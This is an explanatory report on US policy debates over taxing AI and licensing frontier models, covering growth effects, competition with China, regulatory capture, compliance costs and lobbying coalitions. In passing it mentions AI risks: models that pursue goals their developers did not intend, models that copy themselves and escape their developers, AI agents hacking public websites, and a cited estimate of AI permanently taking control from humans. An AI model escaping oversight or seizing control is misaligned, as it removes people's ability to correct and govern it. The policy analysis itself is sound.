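Supporters of AI taxes also fear that governments will run short of money as income moves from wages to capital. ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, because economic growth normally makes up for smaller shifts. It says such a fall has never happened. Muresianu, using a measure that subtracts depreciation and some taxes, finds that labor's share has stayed around 70 percent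 since 1940. These are good reasons to doubt that automation has already damaged the tax base. But revenue can keep growing and still fall short of what the government needs if far more people claim benefits, as Gates describes.

Muresianu would rather pass reforms that make sense whatever happens with AI. He would change unemployment insurance, because employers pay more for it after they lay people off and so are reluctant to hire someone who is changing careers. He would also introduce a value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption, and let companies deduct more of their training costs. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin agrees that the existing kinds of taxes are enough. He told Bloomberg Government that AI is a new way to generate income and consumption, and that governments already know how to tax both.

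### Growth and competition with China

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, thinks AI is driving growth "at a pace that we've never seen before." He argues that taxing it would slow American development and send the work elsewhere. He would rather have decisions about AI made in the United States than in China. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said the push to tax AI companies was "not bad."

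ITIF makes an economic case for Rounds's argument. American productivity often grew by more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office expects only 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap, unless a tax on computing power makes AI more expensive to adopt. It also predicts that the tax would drive investment to other countries, weakening the United States without slowing AI worldwide.

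Muresianu compares an AI tax to a tax meant to slow down the railroads in the 19th century. He cites Federal Reserve research that found lower investment in new technology helps explain why Europe has fallen behind the United States in output per person since 2000. This is evidence that adopting technology slowly hurts a country's economy, but it doesn't show how much a particular tax would slow adoption.

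Casar accepts that his tax may slow adoption by big companies and calls this "a feature as much as a bug," since workers would have more time to adapt. He also rejects a race with China that would leave both Chinese and American workers worse off. In doing so, he states his priorities but doesn't dispute Rounds's prediction that China would gain.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow AI development for safety reasons, does dispute it. Its researchers argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing down American companies would also slow down Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This argument applies to taxes as well as rules, but only to those that slow the development of new models. A tax that reduces the use of existing models in American offices would do little to hold back China.

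### Which taxes reduce investment or use

AI taxes affect companies' decisions in very different ways, though critics often call them anti-growth. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing capacity, sells $110 million of AI services a year later, and has no other costs. Its return is 10 percent. A 3 percent tax on revenue would take $3.3 million, a third of the profit, and reduce the return to 6.7 percent. If the company can raise its prices by about 3 percent, its return recovers and its customers pay instead.

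If the revenue tax were replaced with a 30 percent tax on profit, and the company could deduct the whole investment at once, the deduction would save it $30 million in tax on its other income, so it would effectively invest $70 million. A year later it would pay $33 million in tax and keep $77 million, which is still a 10 percent return. In effect, the government pays 30 percent of the cost and takes 30 percent of the proceeds. Muresianu favors this approach, since it taxes only unusually large profits. It works less well for a young company with no other profits to deduct from, unless the government pays a refund or lets the company use the deduction later with interest.

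| Tax | What it discourages most directly | How easily companies can avoid it by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at US data centers | Building and running data centers in the US | Easily, by using data centers abroad |
| Purchases of computing power | Training models and running them | Fairly easily, unless it covers foreign data centers |
| Tokens sold to US customers | Using AI | With difficulty, because the customers stay |
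| Revenue from US customers | Using AI, and investments with thin margins | With difficulty, for the same reason |
| Profit, after full deduction of costs | Little | By reporting the profit in another country |
| A one-time tax paid in stock | Little, unless investors expect another | With difficulty once the law has set the date |

Rounds's warning about work moving abroad is therefore most convincing for taxes on electricity and computing power. The Tax Foundation raises a similar objection to Wyden's and Warner's plans to end a tax break for data centers, since neither plan would apply to investment in other countries. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate, so a tax on AI services sold in the United States would do less to drive data centers away. Such a tax would still leave companies less income for research.

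The economist Brian Albrecht objects to compute taxes in particular, arguing that data centers are capital and that building more of them makes AI cheaper for everyone. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares the tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. Albrecht would make ladders cheap and, if the government wants to redistribute, tax the coconuts that climbers collect. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood are open to new taxes on AI, but they also argue, in an article for Brookings, that the government should mostly avoid taxing productive capital such as computing power. They think it can reasonably tax final services. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.

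By that standard, Casar's plan puts the higher rate on the wrong users. It would tax AI used by large corporations more heavily than AI used by individuals, but a corporation normally buys AI to produce something else, while an individual is more often the final consumer. The higher corporate rate makes sense as a way to discourage companies from replacing workers, but it is a poor way to raise revenue with the least harm to growth.

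Neither ITIF nor Muresianu estimates how much an AI tax of a given size would reduce growth. A rough calculation suggests that the effect of a modest tax could be small. If AI would otherwise add half a percentage point to productivity growth each year, and a tax permanently reduced that contribution by 3 percent, growth would be 0.015 percentage points lower each year. After ten years, the economy would be about 0.15 percent smaller than without the tax. The loss could be many times larger if the rate were much higher or the tax discouraged a new generation of data centers. Most taxes on AI inputs and use would therefore fairly clearly be "anti-growth", but little is known about how large the effect would be.

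### Customers and small firms

ITIF argues that the higher prices from an AI tax would discourage adoption most among small firms, which have less money to spare. Casar would put the tax on AI providers instead of consumers, but providers could still pass it on to customers. If they passed on all of a 10 percent tax, a small business that spends $10,000 a year on AI would pay $1,000 more.

Large companies would pay more in total, but they could avoid the tax in ways that small businesses can't. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of AI services could encourage companies to develop their own, and that the largest could avoid a tax on rented computing by building their own data centers. Taxing companies' own computing as well would prevent some of this avoidance, and exempting small customers would protect them directly, though each exception makes the law more complicated.

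Faivre and Cen also reply that if a tax is meant to reduce an activity, higher prices for customers are part of how it works. They add that small firms already know how to file taxes, so these firms may find an AI tax easier to comply with than a regulation that requires specialist staff. These replies are reasonable for a tax on a harmful use of AI, but less persuasive when the tax falls on a shopkeeper who uses AI for bookkeeping and has no workers to replace.

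Another objection, quoted by Bloomberg Government, is that it is hard to define one token in a digital world where things can multiply and divide without limit. Companies already count tokens for billing, but Casar would also measure the computing power used, to stop them from manipulating the counts.

### An AI tax as a safety brake

Almost nobody in Congress seems to have defended an AI tax as a way to prevent dangerous AI. Casar comes closest because he welcomes slower adoption, but he wants it for workers' sake. He lists safety protocols against "out-of-control AI" separately, among the other policies he says Congress needs to pass. Sanders proposed his stock tax in one bill and his ban on superintelligence in another. Gates also calls separately for a token tax and for tighter testing of systems that could help bioterrorists, according to TechSpot. A legislator's vote on any of these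 taxes is therefore weak evidence of how willing they are to restrain a dangerous model.

The researchers Faivre and Cen, who thank Warren's office for its comments on their paper, describe catastrophic risk as a cost that AI companies impose on everyone else and do not pay for. They suggest taxing the excess profits of the companies that build the largest models, or reducing the tax for companies whose systems do well on safety tests. But an excess-profits tax would not distinguish safe uses of a model from dangerous ones, and companies could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel also see tax policy as a way to make AI safer, because companies invest heavily in making it more capable and very little in making it safe (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025).

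A tax meant to slow AI development needs a different base from one meant to raise revenue. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues against taxing everyday use of language models and for taxing large training runs, which he thinks pose the greatest danger. Doubling the size of a run would more than double the tax. A treasury that wanted steady revenue would instead tax everyday use, which is widespread and easier to predict.

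The most detailed plan is in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof. It would tax the computing power that AI companies use for their own research, at rates that rise with use, and cap how much each company can use. A second cap would apply to individual training runs. The tax is for risks that grow gradually as models improve, while the caps are for the greatest dangers, which could arise suddenly, such as a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The blogger rejects token taxes as a way to slow research, but he would tax the deployment of powerful AI if it caused mass unemployment. He is not sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable.

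A safety tax would also be very hard to set at the right level. A corrective tax should equal the expected damage, so if a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the tax should be $1 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the tax should be $10 billion. A tax office has no record of past AI catastrophes to help it decide which estimate is right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 model by Guerreiro and colleagues in which taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

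A flat tax also suits AI less well than it suits carbon. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge them all the same price per ton. But in a reply to *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI by taxing data, one reader pointed out that the first company to train a more powerful model creates much of the new risk, while companies that later build something similar add less. A flat tax on data or computing power would charge them all at the same rate.

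More expensive computing would not necessarily make AI safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a post by the blogger quevivasbien, describes a model in which competing developers divide their spending between performance and safety. The "safety tax" in the title is the extra cost of making a system safe, not a government tax. When the developers are identical, higher computing prices improve safety if safety work needs a growing share of computing power as models become more capable. If safety work scales better than performance work, the same price increase makes AI less safe, because developers lose more safety than performance when they cut back. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites an earlier study that compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could go too far and suppress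 useful innovation.

Revenue from a tax could instead pay for safety research. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund this research. Such a tax would not have to slow AI development, and Congress could set the rate based on how much research it wanted to fund.

People mainly concerned about catastrophe have tended to favor rules over taxes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing American AI companies, none of them a tax: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a limit on how advanced a model companies may use to automate their research, and a risk limit enforced by outside assessors. As an example, the group used a 75 percent chance that AI would permanently take control from humans if development continued at full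 speed. At anything near that probability, a tax equal to the expected damage would be more than any company could pay, so it would work as a ban.

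## What are the arguments over safety licensing, and does it protect large AI companies?

A company that pays an AI tax can still release a risky model. Supporters of licensing want someone outside the company to review the model before its release, because they think no payment could make up for a large enough disaster. Critics reply that only the biggest AI companies can afford to pass that review.

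### The case for a license

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from a federal commission. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he wanted an agency that could license AI developers and put them out of business by taking the license away.

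Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, told the senators that he preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. A drugmaker has to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Marcus wanted developers to make a similar case to qualified outside scientists before releasing an AI system to, say, a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall the system afterward.

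Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in the same direction. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed mandatory testing of the largest models by outside experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly, but the proposal is not a licensing scheme.

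All of these proposals would impose requirements before anyone gets hurt. The usual alternative is to let victims sue, but the threat of lawsuits gives a company no reason to guard against damage beyond what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that this kind of gap is a reason to regulate in advance. Licensing solves the problem only if the regulator can tell which models are dangerous.

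Supporters don't trust companies to make that judgment about their own products. Marcus thought the industry's plan "boils down to trust us," and asked why anyone should when so much money is at stake. After AI agents hacked into public websites, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a September 2026 letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Anthropic (2026) also called self-assessment insufficient in its policy proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, which would require each large developer to let an independent evaluator examine its models and publish a review of its risk report.

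The comparison with drugs is weaker for testing. A drug trial usually measures what one product does to one disease, while a general-purpose AI model can do thousands of things. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said at the 2023 hearing that she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, that companies following a rigid list of rules can devote 95 percent of their compliance work to requirements that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks.

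Amodei also wants faster approval for drugs that AI discovers. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He argues that AI itself brings unfamiliar dangers, whereas its uses in fields like medicine mostly need regulators to keep up. But an AI licensing office could become as slow as the FDA. If its tests were poor, it would either approve nearly everything or refuse models for reasons it couldn't defend.

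### Where the capture charge came from

The hearing's best-known witness was Sam Altman, whose company had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. He proposed an agency to license the most powerful AI systems that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards," as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results.

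When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems would need a license, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest. He preferred to license models based on what they could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down startups, open source projects or independent researchers. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one couldn't.

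Marcus then called this danger regulatory capture, in which rules would look like action but only keep out "the little players." Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, also warned that rules can help big companies get bigger.

Others suspected that Altman wanted this. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In his account, the bootleggers were AI executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel that protected them from startups and open source software. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis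 of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

These critics had a stake in licensing too. Andreessen's firm and Ng's fund invest in AI startups, and Meta was giving away its own Llama models. Having a stake in licensing doesn't make the critics' arguments or OpenAI's warnings false.

By 2026 the charge was so familiar that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted it when announcing Amodei's June proposals. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open source AI. Trump called the danger a hoax and asked when the leaders of any industry had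 ever wanted rules that, if strictly enforced, would lead them to "oblivion and bankruptcy."

In his question, Trump assumed that strict rules would ruin the AI companies. That conflicts with the charge of regulatory capture from Ng, LeCun and Andreessen, who thought that rules would make the companies richer. One rule can't do both to the same company, but a company could call for strict rules because it expects to get mild ones.

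Industry leaders have asked for strict rules before, usually ones they expected to survive. Philip Morris, which made about half of the cigarettes sold in the United States, supported the 2009 law that let the FDA regulate tobacco. Its rivals nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." The law restricted advertising, which new brands need more than famous ones do. It also required FDA review of new products but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. Public health groups also supported the law, for different reasons.

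### What compliance would cost

A license can protect large companies most directly through its fixed cost. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year, enough to pay for 20 specialists at $400,000 each and $2 million of outside testing. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million, which might leave the smaller company with no profit.

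Anthropic's framework would spare small companies this cost. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few companies would meet these conditions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out. They include Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

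| Annual AI revenue | $10 million cost, no exemption | $10 million cost, companies under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the exemption, no company pays more than 2 percent of its revenue. A company about to reach $500 million in revenue would have a reason to stay just below that amount, but few companies would give up much growth to save $10 million.

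A compute threshold on its own works less well. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A company with $50 million in revenue might well raise that much and would then face the full 20 percent. At California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the run would cost about $140 million. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies. Altman told Ossoff that the threshold would have to change over time. CSIS notes that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

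Nobody knows what a license would cost, since no American legislature has created one for frontier models. Estimates for other rules vary widely. A 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system for a high-risk AI product at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That would be less than 1 percent of revenue for the $50 million company. Drug makers pay the FDA more than $4 million to apply for approval, and their clinical trials cost far more, though the agency can waive the fee for a small company's first drug. An AI license that consisted mostly of paperwork might cost about as much as the European system, while one that required months of expert testing could cost more than $10 million.

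Privacy law offers some evidence of how fixed costs affect competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising. The regulation is not a license, and it gives small companies few exemptions, so its costs are closer to those in the table's first column than to those in the second.

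Frontier AI was also concentrated before anyone proposed to license it. Altman told Senator Cory Booker in 2023 that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. A $10 million licensing cost would add only 1 percent to a research budget of $1 billion a year. Chips and staff are a much bigger obstacle to a new frontier company than a license would be.

### Delay, standards and open models

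A review takes time as well as money. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would use up a quarter of its cash during a three-month review. An established company could cover its expenses with sales of its older models.

Delay can also hurt the market leader. If a company expects its new model to be the best available for six months, a three-month review uses up half of that time while competitors catch up. The leader's model will often be unlike anything reviewers have seen before, and they may approve similar models more quickly later. A short review would do much less damage. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and 21 days is about 12 percent of a six-month lead.

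Companies could gain more by writing the tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and the industry knows much more than its regulator. All three are true of AI. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that the companies would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

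The aviation comparison raises doubts on this point. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee blamed the company's mistakes and the agency's weak oversight.

AI companies might get an even larger role. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked with the industry about a system modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation would let government-approved private firms eventually take over some of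 the checking, but insists that they can never replace the government's authority.

Anthropic's framework addresses part of this problem. It warns that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund, rather than the company under review, could pay the evaluators. These safeguards would help with individual reviews, but someone would still have to set the standard for passing.

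A license's standards matter most for open-weight models. A license might require developers to monitor how people use their models and to withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI can do this because its main models run on computers it controls, but a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a license would therefore amount to a ban on powerful open-weight models, and would remove some of the cheapest competition that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic face. Ng and Sacks both had this effect in mind.

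But the same fact is a reason to license these models. If a developer can't recall a model that helps people make biological weapons, a check before release is more valuable. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would benefit closed companies whether or not they had any part in creating it.

Exempting small developers would protect most open-weight projects, but under Anthropic's thresholds, a company with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget could publish a dangerous model without any of the proposed checks. Altman admitted in 2023 that smaller models could still cause great harm. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would bring back the costs that critics complain about. An American license also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model online.

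### What the companies have done

If licensing protects the leading AI companies, they should be lobbying for it. Most have done the opposite.

OpenAI's record is the least consistent. In 2022, the company urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, according to documents Time published in June 2023. The next year, Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. The two positions are compatible because he wanted licenses mainly for more powerful future systems, but together they would have put the strictest rules on models that OpenAI was not yet selling.

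By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told another Senate hearing that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," as Fortune (2025) reported. The Washington Post quoted him as saying it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release.

OpenAI moved partway back toward licensing in June 2026, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a critical commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a model. It also found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the testing methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. In July, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI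 safety through state and federal action*, praised the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which requires a license.

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, and in some ways the accusation of regulatory capture fits it better. It supported the laws in all three states. But Amodei admits to "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. After the legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

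Anthropic's 2026 framework exempts small developers, as the company's earlier disclosure proposal also did, according to PPC Land. In extreme cases, it would also let the government restrict models that are already on sale. A company seeking protection from newcomers would do roughly the reverse, burdening small rivals and exempting its own existing models. But the framework also offers lawmakers several ways to limit the regulator, such as barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk or requiring it to go to court first. These limits guard against abuse, but they also make Anthropic less likely to lose the right to sell a model.

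Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large companies. It already publishes safety reports like those its framework would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. In a letter on November 30, 2026, Amodei again asked the government to regulate the whole industry and pointed out that Anthropic had adopted some of his proposals voluntarily. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which sets the company back. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for his ideas outside Anthropic. If the rules protected all the leading companies, the others would have more reason to welcome his ideas.

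According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry groups also opposed a milder federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, even though it would override some state laws. Civil society and labor groups opposed it too.

Outsiders can only partly check what companies lobby for in private. Federal disclosure forms list what a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not whether it supported or opposed them. The OpenAI documents from 2022 show the company asking for lighter rules than its chief executive soon recommended in public, rather than secretly seeking a strict license to shut out startups.

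*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, warns of regulatory capture. But it observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers to competition in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. So far, AI companies seem to be trying more to keep rules light and uniform than to keep out competitors. That is also a kind of capture, but it makes a strict license less likely.

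### Whether a tax is easier on newcomers

A tax can also favor established companies, depending on its design. A flat tax of $1 per million tokens would raise the price of a model that sells for $10 per million tokens by 10 percent, but it would triple the price of one that sells for 50 cents. New companies and those that host open-weight models often compete on price, so they would lose customers to the more expensive models. A tax on the value of the tokens, like the one in Casar's bill, avoids this problem because it takes the same percentage from everyone.

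A tax on training would resemble the exemption for old cigarettes. A company that trained its best model before the tax began would owe nothing on it, while a newcomer would have to pay the tax to catch up. A revenue tax falls hardest on companies with thin margins. A 3 percent tax takes a tenth of the profit from a company that makes 30 cents of profit on every dollar of sales, and more than half from one that makes 5 cents. A startup losing money would still owe the tax unless the law exempted it.

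Still, a percentage tax on sales has less potential to protect large companies than a license does, because the tax owed grows with a company's sales and no company has to wait for approval. The difference is smaller if lawmakers write good exemptions into the license.

### Political leverage over companies

Some opponents worry more that politicians would use licensing to control AI companies than that the companies would control the regulator. Every developer would need a license, so officials could demand favors in return for granting one, such as changes to what a chatbot says about the president.

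In a recent example from broadcasting, Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, suggested in September 2025 that television stations could face fines or lose their licenses over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours, even though Carr had not revoked any licenses, and brought it back the following week.

AI companies have reason to expect similar treatment. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Basu reported that in September Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A licensing office that answered to him would judge models from companies he had accused of conspiring against the country.

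*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that many special interests besides AI companies could try to sway a central regulator. For instance, professional associations might ask it to reject models that could replace their members, and call this a matter of safety.

Amodei thinks AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he would limit a licensing agency's power to block models to four specific risks. Anthropic's framework would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a fast appeal to the courts. These safeguards would probably deter the crudest abuses of that power. But a company that wins its appeal after three months has still lost three months of sales, so it may prefer to do what officials want rather than appeal.

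Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect, because outsiders who can't see the test results can't tell whether officials rejected a model for safety reasons. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, supported OpenAI's plan to have a civilian agency do most of the testing without classifying it. He feared that the classified process in Trump's executive order could turn testing into a mandatory license in practice.

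Taxes give officials less of this power because Congress sets the rate and companies with the same sales owe the same amount. Lawmakers can still threaten an unpopular company with a higher tax, but they would have to pass a law to carry out the threat.

### Competition with China

In 2023, Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked Altman what could go wrong with a new AI agency. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that China or someone else would get ahead. Republican leaders now make the same argument against regulation in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation," and Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way.

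China does regulate AI, however. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. This shows that a country can require approval before release and keep producing advanced models, but it doesn't show that China would accept a license to prevent catastrophes, because the assessment is largely about political content.

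How much a license would reduce the United States' lead in AI depends on when it applies. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and every new model has to wait three weeks for approval. If developers can work on the next model while they wait, each release comes three weeks later, and the lead shrinks to a little over five months and stays there. If a developer must instead stop work for three weeks before training each model, and it trains four models a year, it loses 12 weeks every year, and the lead would be almost gone in two years.

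A short review before release is therefore much less risky for American competitiveness than a license to train. It also does less for safety, because a model can cause harm before its release, for example by escaping from the company that built it or by helping to build a more dangerous successor. People who fear those risks more than misuse by the public will want the license that slows development the most.

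Amodei would reduce the conflict by slowing China down as well. He wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules that other countries could join later. Chip controls could give American regulators more time, but they don't stop Chinese companies from developing dangerous models with the chips they already have. Graham told Altman in 2023 that Congress would "never quite get this right" unless it dealt with China too.

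## Who supports and opposes each, and who spends money on it?

Interest groups and donors have fought mostly over whether Congress should override state AI laws. That question affects safety licensing only indirectly and has almost nothing to do with AI taxes. Few of the groups have a documented position on both a tax and a license, so readers can easily infer too much from a signature or a donation.

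### Letters to Congress

On January 28, 2026, 43 organizations urged Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it writes a national framework. The signers of their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), include eleven state and regional think tanks, free-market groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, and trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. Another signer, Build American AI, is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC with backers in the AI industry, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A super PAC may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates.

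The signers argued that large firms can absorb the cost of complying with many different state laws, while startups can't. Critics of licensing make the same fixed-cost argument. Some of the signers, however, were trade associations whose members include Google and Meta.

A second letter, on March 24, supported President Trump's proposed national framework. Independent Women (2026) published it with 32 signatures. Of these, 28 came from organizations that had also signed the January letter, so both letters came from largely the same coalition.

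The Senate Commerce Committee's undated *List of Supporting Organizations* lists a broader group of 41 organizations, only seven of which signed the January letter. The group includes the Club for Growth, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list doesn't specify which proposal they supported, but it was probably preemption of state AI laws.

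Many of these supporters buy AI rather than build it. The National Retail Federation, the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association are on the committee's list. Some state AI laws apply to businesses that use AI, for example in hiring or in setting prices, so retailers and landlords have their own reasons to oppose them. A license for frontier developers would not apply to a meatpacker, so the Meat Institute's presence on the list doesn't mean it opposes one.

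More than 130 organizations wrote to Congress in June 2026 to oppose the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026) describes the signers as tech oversight, labor, community and consumer groups. They urged Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026).

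A position on preemption mainly shows which level of government someone trusts, or expects to be more lenient. A person could sign that letter and still think licensing goes too far. A company could support preemption and also want a federal license, because it would rather deal with one regulator than fifty. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal combined preemption with a federal evaluation, but not a license.

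### Which of these groups have a position on AI taxes

The January and March letters don't mention taxes, and neither do the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform announcements of the June letter.

Americans for Tax Reform comes closest to a stated position, but on a different tax. It joined 18 organizations in urging the Trump administration to act against digital services taxes, which other countries charge on the revenue of large technology companies. It objects that these taxes single out American firms, which would not be a reason to oppose an American tax on AI. It also objects that customers end up paying, citing French economic modeling in which users bore about 90 percent of the cost. That objection would apply to a token tax.

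The group's president, Grover Norquist, is best known for a pledge in which politicians promise to oppose higher income tax rates and any cut in deductions that isn't offset by lower rates. A member of Congress who signed it would break it by voting to end bonus depreciation for data centers without also cutting rates. The pledge doesn't cover a token tax, which is not an income tax. Norquist seems very unlikely to support one, but that is a guess.

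ITIF and the Tax Foundation, where Muresianu works, are the clearest opponents of AI taxes, but they are not part of these coalitions. Neither signed the January or March letter, and neither is on the Senate committee's list.

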